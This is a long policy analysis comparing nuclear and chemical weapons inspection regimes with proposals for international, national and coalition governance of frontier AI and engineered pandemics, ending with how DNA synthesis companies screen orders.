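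The inspectors did notice a problem in North Korea. In the early 1990s, intelligence from member states pointed to undeclared plutonium production, and the IAEA demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, which did not stop the programme.

Iran is the current test of international inspection. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's key nuclear sites since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed some of them. A second war began in February 2026, and since then inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr power plant. Before the 2025 strikes, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs,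 using the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb. The agency now says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared material.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. Russia and China, which both have a veto there, side with Iran. In November the three governments said full inspections could resume only once attacks and threats against Iran ended, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

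Iran is a better test of the use of force than of the strongest checks, because it never ratified the Additional Protocol. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for the military action in their proposed treaty. Yet after those strikes, inspectors lost track of the uranium they had previously been able to measure. Iran was already withholding some cooperation, but a treaty that combines inspections with air strikes has to allow for the possibility that the strikes will undo the inspectors' work.

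### The OPCW's record

The OPCW has done better at confirming that states have disarmed. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all, most of it Russian or American. It has also verified the destruction of most of the 97 production facilities that members declared. These governments had decided to give up the weapons and wanted others to see that they had.

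Syria had made no such decision. It joined in 2013 under Western pressure after poison gas attacks and declared 26 sites. The OPCW announced in 2014 that the declared stockpile was gone, but the government of Bashar Assad went on to use sarin and chlorine against civilians. Inspectors doubted the declaration from early on and raised 26 issues with it over 11 years, of which 19 were still unresolved in 2025, according to the United Nations' *International Support Key to Fully Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

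The members' main penalty was to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time they had done this to any country. They had a stronger tool for finding out the truth, since any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspect site in another member state, but no government used that right in the treaty's first 25 years.

The sites finally opened after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such verification in Syria since 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). More than 100 other sites may have played a part in the programme. Russia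 still disputes the findings against the old government.

Both agencies are good at checking what a government declares, and they can notice when a declaration is inconsistent. But finding out what a hostile government is hiding has usually required intelligence, a lost war or a new regime.

### Chips and uranium

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" say nuclear material is unusually easy to check because it is scarce, it gives off radiation, and the amount a bomb needs does not change. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not another that looked the same. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation, because they carried different warheads. No comparable measurement shows in advance what harm an AI model could do.

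Software is also easy to copy. If someone steals uranium, an inspector may find a gap in the inventory, but a stolen model leaves no gap because the owner still has the original. The thief needs far less computing power to run the model than its developer needed to train it. An inspectorate therefore has to step in before or during training, since it cannot recover a model that has spread. Pathogens pose a similar problem because they can multiply from a tiny sample.

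Supporters of an inspectorate reply that inspectors should count chips instead of models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Only three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could therefore, in principle, follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip register to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, and controls on chip-making equipment to limits on uranium enrichment.

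This reply works well for new chips but less well for the millions that companies have already sold. Epoch AI, a research group, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to their owners. It has identified the facilities housing just 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres with the power of about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones. The MIRI treaty would require inspectors to find clusters as small as 17 H100s.

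The comparison with uranium also gets weaker over time, because a bomb will need as much uranium in 2030 as it does now, while a model of a given ability will probably need far fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could still monitor known facilities and new chips, but that finding hidden facilities would become infeasible. If they are right, an agency could do a lot if it started soon, but might be too late if it started in ten years.

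### The two governments that matter most

The nuclear system also had a political advantage that an AI inspectorate would lack. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and did not have to accept the same inspections. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the two leading powers, the United States and China.

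Rivals have accepted this kind of checking before. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent is START, the 1991 treaty in which Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. The two sides inspected each other hundreds of times in the first few years. But START took nine years of on-and-off negotiation and had a 15-year limit, and either side could leave with six months' notice. Both governments also had a clear idea of what nuclear war would do, but they do not agree on how dangerous AI is.

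Supporters can reply that an inspectorate does not have to start out strong, because the IAEA gained its best powers after it failed in Iraq. That hope is reasonable if the harm is something like a serious cyberattack, which governments could survive and learn from. It is much less reassuring to anyone who shares MIRI's fears, since Scher and colleagues think the first failure could leave no chance to learn from it. The Additional Protocol also took six years to write, and Iran still does not apply it. An AI agency would likewise depend on states' consent.

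## The case for national control

An AI agency would need American consent more than any other country's, and the current American government has already refused it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. In Delhi in February 2026 he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The Trump administration takes a similar view of international health governance and left the WHO in January 2026.

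The administration thinks national governments should make these decisions because they answer to voters, while authoritarian states have a say in international bodies. It also fears that central control would slow useful technology, and it sees WHO's handling of COVID-19 as proof that international bodies fail when countries rely on them.

### Keeping AI rules at home

If an American regulator blocks a useful medical model or allows a dangerous one, voters can punish the politicians responsible, but they cannot vote out a UN panel. Kratsios (2026) argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people.

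American officials also distrust other UN members. When the General Assembly voted on the UN AI Panel, the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace said her country would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the UN had chosen the Panel's members in a "non-transparent way", according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

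This suspicion has some basis. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025), from the American think tank CSIS, argues that China's Communist Party sees AI governance through the UN as a chance to blunt the American lead. In the same Security Council debate, China's vice foreign minister attacked "high fences around a small yard", meaning American limits on technology exports. Global rules that China helped write might therefore restrict one of Washington's main tools against China.

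Kratsios based his argument about innovation on a comparison with nuclear power, whose potential he said the world had left unrealised for decades out of fear. He thinks rules built around speculative risks protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He also warned that central control, introduced in the name of safety, could serve tyrants. Another advantage of national control is that countries can see the results of another country's bad rule and do something different, which they cannot do if the same rule applies everywhere.

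These objections seem overstated against the UN's current bodies, though, since neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can bind anyone. A defender of the American position would answer that weak bodies can lead to strong rules, and that the AI Panel's supporters hope it will prepare the way for a treaty, as the UN's climate panel did. The United States can reasonably oppose these bodies if it opposes a treaty, but it then gives up influence over what the Panel studies and what the Dialogue discusses, and CSIS expects China to fill the gap.

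The argument about voters has a bigger problem, because most people who use the leading American AI platforms cannot vote in American elections either. Kratsios said in Delhi that a billion people use these platforms and that more than three-quarters of them live outside the United States.

He proposes that each country own its AI systems and keep its data at home. The United States would help through an export programme, with loans, a World Bank fund and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps. A government would then have more control over the servers and data, and could train an American open-source model in its own languages. It would still have no say in how the American developer built or tested the original model.

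It is also hard for other countries to write stricter rules of their own. In Brussels in April 2026, the American official Jacob Helberg warned that the European Union's regulations were driving American companies away, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). In practice, "local" governance seems to mean that other countries are free to regulate AI but the United States will press them not to.

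The United States held a different view until recently. In 2019, during Trump's first term, it endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in 2020 it helped found an international partnership on AI. The Biden administration led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. CSIS dates the sharpest break to the 2025 Security Council speech. One drawback of accountability to voters is that other governments cannot count on an American commitment to outlast an election.

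### Leaving the World Health Organization

Trump announced the US withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 22 January 2026 after a year's notice. In *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the US health department (HHS) accuses WHO of declaring the COVID-19 emergency too late, praising China's response despite evidence that China had suppressed information, and being slow to recognise that the virus spread through the air. The department also says WHO has not made serious reforms since.

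The criticism that international bodies act too slowly is partly fair. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and the independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought it could have done so about a week earlier. But the panel also found that many national governments then wasted most of February, after WHO had issued its highest alert, so the criticism applies to them too.

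The department's complaint about the origins of COVID-19 is harder to reconcile with the case for sovereignty. China refused to hand over genetic sequences from early patients or information about safety at the Wuhan laboratories, and WHO had no power to compel it. China was using the same freedom to refuse outsiders that the United States claims over AI. An organisation with the power to enter the Wuhan laboratories would also have had the power to enter American ones.

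The administration had already turned down changes to WHO's International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks. WHO's members adopted the changes in 2024, and an amendment binds every country that does not object before a deadline. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, rejected the changes in July 2025, arguing that they would give WHO too much influence over American policy.

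Under the International Health Regulations, with or without the amendments, WHO can recommend a lockdown or a travel ban but cannot order one. The procedure for adopting amendments is more open to criticism, because a country that stays silent can take on new duties without a vote in its legislature. However, the United States objected in time and is not bound by the amendments, so the existing right to object worked as a safeguard.

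### What the withdrawal cost WHO

The United States had supplied about 18% of WHO's money, according to The New Arab's *WHO to shed over 2,000 jobs by mid-2026, document shows* (2025). WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and in May 2026 it was still $420 million short of the reduced budget. By mid-March 2026, 2,507 staff had left, about half of them because WHO had abolished their posts. Sassmannshausen (2026) reported in *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* that the workforce would shrink by nearly a quarter in total by the middle of the year.

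The cuts to emergency work matter most for pandemics. WHO keeps a contingency fund to pay for the first days of a response, before donors have time to give. It should hold $100 million but had fallen below $20 million by May. An engineered outbreak would probably look like a natural one at first, so the same fund would have to pay for the early response.

Other Western governments also cut health aid in 2025, and 46 members besides the United States failed to pay that year's dues on time, although the United States accounted for 75% of the unpaid amount, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* (2026). WHO was also very vulnerable to any large donor changing its mind, because 83% of its 2025 revenue came from voluntary contributions, most of which it could spend only on what the donors had chosen. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of WHO, wants membership fees to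 cover half the base budget so that the organisation is no longer "a contractor to the biggest donors", according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026). If members pay those higher fees, WHO could become smaller but more independent, which is close to what its American critics said they wanted.

The legal status of the American withdrawal from WHO is disputed. WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but the United States reserved a right to leave when it joined in 1948, on condition that it gave a year's notice and paid its dues. It gave the notice but still owes about $280 million for 2024 and 2025, so WHO's members do not recognise the withdrawal as complete. In May 2026 a committee of WHO's assembly agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the debt remains, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s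 Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026). The suspension is unlikely to influence the American government, which says it has already left.

### Where the position bends

The United States has never rejected international control completely. The day before Kratsios addressed the Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system.

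In June 2026 Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure. That same week Trump signed an order that asks AI companies to let the government review their models before release, though companies can decline.

Trump's remarks on domestic rules are hard to reconcile. In an interview published in October, he said that the Justice Department and the FBI were his "guardrail", meaning that the government would prosecute companies that did "bad things" and otherwise leave them alone. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he told CBS in November, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not put the United States far behind China.

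Ten days later he spoke to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, and reports of what he said differ. A Bloomberg report, which ran as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Three others, including Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), have him opposing "globalist regulation". The first wording would rule out strong American laws as well as international ones, while the second would rule out only international ones and so fits better with his comment about guardrails. But every version also has him opposing "anything to control" AI, so the speech is poor evidence that he would accept strict rules at home.

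The United States also applies its rules beyond its borders. That same month the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence before supplying customers with advanced American chips, in order to stop China from using the chips remotely. Washington can defend this as a condition of buying American technology, but the affected businesses are in countries whose citizens had no say in the rule.

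### Other governments guard their sovereignty too

Only the United States rejected global governance of AI outright at the Security Council, but many other governments want limits on such governance. CSIS notes that many states that backed the Dialogue also stressed their own sovereignty. Russia and India have argued against a new treaty on autonomous weapons. In health, Argentina has followed the United States in announcing that it will leave WHO, and Uganda went against WHO's advice by closing its border with the Democratic Republic of Congo during the 2026 Ebola outbreak.

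China backs a central role for the UN in AI, but it supported a Panel that has no right to inspect Chinese companies. The American position is therefore less unusual than it appears from the 117 to 2 vote on the Panel.

### Harm that starts abroad

The case for national control is strongest when the danger comes from a company at home. If an American model could help someone build a pathogen, Congress could require tests and ban its release, with fines or prison for executives who disobeyed. A treaty would take years to negotiate and would still have to work through American law. But the government might not use this power. Prosecutors normally act after a crime, which would be too late in a pandemic, and the current review before release is voluntary.

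National law is weakest against harm that begins abroad. American officials cannot inspect a laboratory in another country without that country's permission, and they cannot order a foreign company to withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Spain's delegate said after the vote on the Panel that AI demands rules "that no State can build by itself", according to the United Nations record of the meeting.

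Defenders of national control reply that a powerful country has other ways to protect itself. It can deny rivals the equipment they need, make deals with governments it trusts and strengthen its own defences.

Export controls can slow a foreign AI developer, and a government can impose them without other countries' approval. But they have the same problems as inspections that count chips, and smugglers get around them. The controls therefore delay foreign developers rather than stop them, and they cannot recall a dangerous model or contain an outbreak.

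Countries can make deals faster than treaties. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies, infrastructure and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. China did not sign, so the declaration does nothing about the safety of Chinese models.

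The 2026 Ebola outbreak was the first serious test of the American approach in health. WHO declared an emergency in May, and by 11 June Congo and Uganda had confirmed 695 cases and 138 deaths. For the first time in an Ebola outbreak, the United States did not formally coordinate with WHO, according to KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time*. Axios' *Ebola outbreak raises alarms about Trump's global health moves* (2026) reported that the administration answered critics by pointing to up to 50 treatment clinics it was funding and about 130 staff from its disease control agency, the CDC, in the two countries.

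A national response can put people and money on the ground, but the US response relied heavily on CDC offices that were already there, and it still relied on WHO. In Health Policy Watch's *US Support for Ebola Response is Unclear Amid Opaque Funds Disbursement*, Lawrence Gostin, an American professor of global health law and a critic of the US withdrawal from WHO, described contact between the US and WHO as "inconsistent and erratic", with information often flowing only from WHO to the CDC. It is hard to say how much this affected the outbreak, which began in a conflict zone and involved a species of Ebola with no readily available vaccine.

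The administration has proposed its own global disease surveillance system, which would reduce this dependence on WHO. Good Authority's *Hantavirus and Ebola strain a post-Trump global health system* puts the estimated cost at up to three times what the United States used to pay WHO each year, and says the system is unlikely to match what WHO can already do. Even with its own system, the United States would still need other governments to let it collect the data.

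## The case for smaller coalitions and industry standards

A government that needs other countries' help can ask a few of them instead of all 193 UN members. Some people would rather begin with the few states, companies and technical bodies that understand a danger and can act on it. For frontier AI, these are the countries where the developers work, the government institutes that test models, and the developers themselves. For engineered pandemics, the best-developed example is an arrangement among companies that make DNA to order.

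Supporters of smaller coalitions argue that few parties matter, since the United States and China hold most of the leading computing power. A small group can also avoid the consensus rule, act within months and let companies sign alongside governments.

Smaller coalitions are limited because their commitments don't bind anyone outside them. Neither the United States nor China joined the main Western-led AI declarations of 2026, so the value of those declarations depends on whether they can gain more signatories.

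### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries attending, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. The name and focus changed over the three summits that followed.

| Summit | Official name | Who endorsed the main text | Main subject |
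|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | Severe risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 10 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | 58 countries, without the United States or Britain | Access, jobs, energy and open AI |
| Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Development and shared benefits |

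At the Seoul AI summit, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, made the firmest promises of any summit in the series. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

By the Paris summit, safety was one item among many. The summit text, reproduced in the Canadian Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists "safe" alongside open, inclusive, transparent and ethical. Participants gave more space to AI's energy use and its effect on jobs. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted China among the 58 signatories. The two best-known refusals to sign had opposite motives. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, while the British government complained that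 the text did too little on national security and global governance.

Each host chose its own agenda, and the summits had no permanent staff to keep them to the original one. Attendance also grew, with participants from over 100 countries at the Paris summit in 2025, most of whom had more immediate concerns than the behaviour of frontier models. The change in agenda is therefore poor evidence against small coalitions, because the summits were no longer small by then. It is better evidence that a group can lose its focus when it admits everyone and requires nothing of them.

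### Safety institutes and a shared scientific report

Two other results of Bletchley have lasted better. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government teams that test models. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States formed a network of such bodies.

In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Nobody can set a common safety limit until two laboratories that test the same model get the same result. Making the tests consistent requires a few dozen specialists far more than a vote of the General Assembly.

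The word "safety" has mostly disappeared from the names of these bodies. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in 2025, its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States stayed in the network even while rejecting "global governance", so technical cooperation seems able to continue under political conditions that would prevent a treaty. China has never been a member of the network.

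The other result was the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. About 30 governments, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated experts to advise on it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, six months after Bletchley, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates between them. By comparison, the UN Panel published its preliminary report 21 months after governments agreed to create the panel.

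The small group's speed is an advantage, but the United States declined to back the 2026 report after backing the previous one.

### The Norwegian-Finnish call

Interest in controlling frontier AI revived in 2026, after AI agents broke into real computer systems. On 21 September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a statement with 20 other leaders. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026) lists the first names, which covered 20 states and the European Commission. The total later reached 32 states and the Commission.

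The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

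This small coalition is partly campaigning for a large institution. Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also favours something like the IAEA within the UN, but he left the form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Støre considers the G7 and G20, two groups of large economies, more focused places to advance the discussion. The organisers also decided not to ask for a pause or slowdown, which probably made signing easier.

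The statement is not binding. It creates no agency or testing regime and leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the first list. That same week, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

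A sharper criticism came from Matthias Spielkamp, director of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a world agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He thinks the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing existing laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. If he is right, the most useful coalition would be the EU and the United States, but it would need a willing American government, which Støre and Stubb cannot provide.

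Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called on the United States, China and France to regulate AI together with Canada (Yeni Şafak, *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*). He has also suggested a "technology stability" board to other leaders. When reporters asked Canada's AI minister whether the country was leading these efforts, he pointed to domestic legislation.

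### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought political leaders and the heads of AI companies together at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, then held a meeting on 9 November, partly by video, with about 50 participants. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists leaders from eight other countries, including Britain and Japan, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

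The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six states signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists the other signatories as four civil society organisations and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Five of the six states had already signed the Norwegian-Finnish call, so the companies were the new element.

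Their promises were more specific than anything from the Geneva Dialogue:

- Developers will publish their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build in a way to shut them down.
- Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and will open confidential channels for whistleblowers.
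- Together they will agree on a common framework for testing, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository, and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents.

The tests under the Paris Call are to focus on cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. This makes the Call one of the few agreements that address the overlap between AI and engineered pandemics.

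The text has no deadline, penalty or common limit on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the companies accept outside testing only "where appropriate" and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the agreement lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

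The public repository might still do some good. If results appear in one format, customers and journalists can see which developers have submitted nothing. The pressure would be mild and would fall mostly on companies that had signed.

Google and Meta were among those that did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and no Chinese developer signed either. Bessent attended, but the United States did not join. Britain and Japan took part but are not on the official list of signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI near the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 would be a harder test because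 it includes both the United States and China.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has been building its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and ten African countries also joined.

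Unlike the Western initiatives, WAICO is a formal intergovernmental organisation with a founding agreement and a permanent headquarters. Its members want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair" and to develop in an orderly way, but these aims are vaguer than those of the Western initiatives and include no tests or thresholds for frontier models. China could still use the organisation to spread its technical standards and to offer training and equipment, which many developing countries want more than they want rules on catastrophic risk.

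The founders pledged to uphold the UN Charter, Guterres attended the ceremony, and Kazakhstan signed both the WAICO agreement and the Norwegian-Finnish call, so this is not simply a bloc that shuts out the other one. But a country that adopts one group's tests and incident reports may find that the other group does not recognise them, and then somebody will have to reconcile the two systems.

### What the United States and China agreed

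Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington meeting produced the firmest results on AI, because both governments published nearly the same wording, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. They established a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session due in November. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, which the press compared to the Cold War nuclear hotline, and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, the latter according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

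AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as saying of AI before the summit, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and reports that he claimed China agreed. So the two leaders agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither accepted a limit on what his country's companies may build.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Without those details, an official in Beijing warned about an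 escaped American model would not know whether to expect technical data, a request for help or nothing further.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after Shenzhen, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This would go further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese version, in which Xi wants the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Until the governments publish a joint text, the military promise rests on one American official's account. Bessent also did not make clear whether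 the dialogue session due that month had taken place.

The talks show a trade-off across all the AI coalitions, in which the group with the most power over the technology has promised the least.

### How a DNA company screens an order

In biology, the most important coalition is made up of companies. Scientists no longer need a sample of an organism to work with its genes, because they can send a sequence to a company that builds the DNA chemically and ships it. Researchers use this DNA to make vaccines, tests and enzymes, but someone could also order genetic material from a pathogen that they could never lawfully obtain. A seller that checks its orders is one of the few outsiders with a chance to notice such an attempt.

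The usual procedure has five steps:

1. **The customer.** The company confirms the buyer's identity, institution and address, and looks for the name on government sanctions and export-control lists. Many companies refuse to sell to private individuals.
2. **The sequence.** Software compares the ordered DNA, and the proteins it would produce, with databases of known organisms. It flags the order if the closest match is a pathogen or toxin that governments control.
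3. **The review.** A trained biologist examines the flag. Many are false alarms, because dangerous organisms share ordinary genes with harmless relatives.
4. **The questions.** If the concern remains, the company asks what the DNA is for and whether the laboratory has the necessary permits and safety approval.
5. **The decision.** The company fills or refuses the order, reports suspicious buyers to the authorities and keeps its records so that investigators can trace a sale later.

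Sequence checks and customer checks each catch problems that the other can miss. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order genes from a dangerous virus, and a supplier can distinguish it from someone with no such reason only by knowing who the customer is.

### Who screens, and who has to

Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. The consortium now has several dozen members and estimates that they hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That estimate has circulated for years, and it fits gene-length DNA better than the short strands that many more companies sell. Roughly a fifth of the market, and possibly more, is therefore outside the protocol, although some non-members screen anyway.

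Cost is one reason a small DNA synthesis company might not screen its orders. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva that began work in 2024, offers free screening software and helps companies check customers consistently.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, added a formal standard that same year, ISO 20688-2. It covers the quality of synthetic genes and includes requirements to screen sequences and customers. ISO standards are voluntary, but an auditor can check a company against one, and a government or university can write one into a law or purchasing contract. Chinese and American bodies both belong to ISO, so a standard can be adopted on both sides of the political divide that splits the AI coalitions.

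Governments have mostly relied on advice and funding conditions instead of directly requiring sellers by law to screen. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The United States went a little further that year with a framework that let scientists with federal grants buy only from companies that attested to screening. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory across the EU, as part of a wider biotechnology law that needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. In early 2026 two American senators, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced a bill to require screening in the United States.

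In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology revealed that 36 of 38 companies had shipped them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in an exercise approved by the FBI. The fragments were not a working virus, but the result shows that joining a voluntary scheme and having a written protocol do not guarantee that a company will check orders carefully.

In the other test, a team led by Microsoft scientists found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. The team privately told the software's makers, who wrote a fix before the study appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to be dangerous. IBBIS controls who may see the sensitive data. The BWC's 189 parties probably could not have done the same thing quietly and in time.

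### Excluded states and havens

The first objection to smaller coalitions is that they are unfair, the same complaint that led the General Assembly to create the Global Dialogue. Six governments and ten companies wrote rules in Paris that could shape which AI products reach Nairobi or Dhaka. A government that had no part in writing a standard also has little reason to enforce it.

Excluded states can also form a rival group that competes for members. Each group then has a reason to keep its rules light, because a country that finds one set too demanding can join the other. WAICO and the Paris Call do not yet require enough for this to happen, but it would become a danger if either began to require inspections or limits on training.

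The more immediate danger is that developers and buyers can avoid the rules by going elsewhere. A developer that dislikes the coalition's tests can train its model in a non-member country. A buyer whom one DNA company refuses can try another, and companies do not routinely tell each other about the orders they turn down. Some laboratories make DNA on their own benchtop machines, so no outside company checks the sequence unless the machine's maker has built in screening. An arrangement that covers 80% of a market may inconvenience legitimate buyers while a determined attacker looks for a seller in the remaining 20%.

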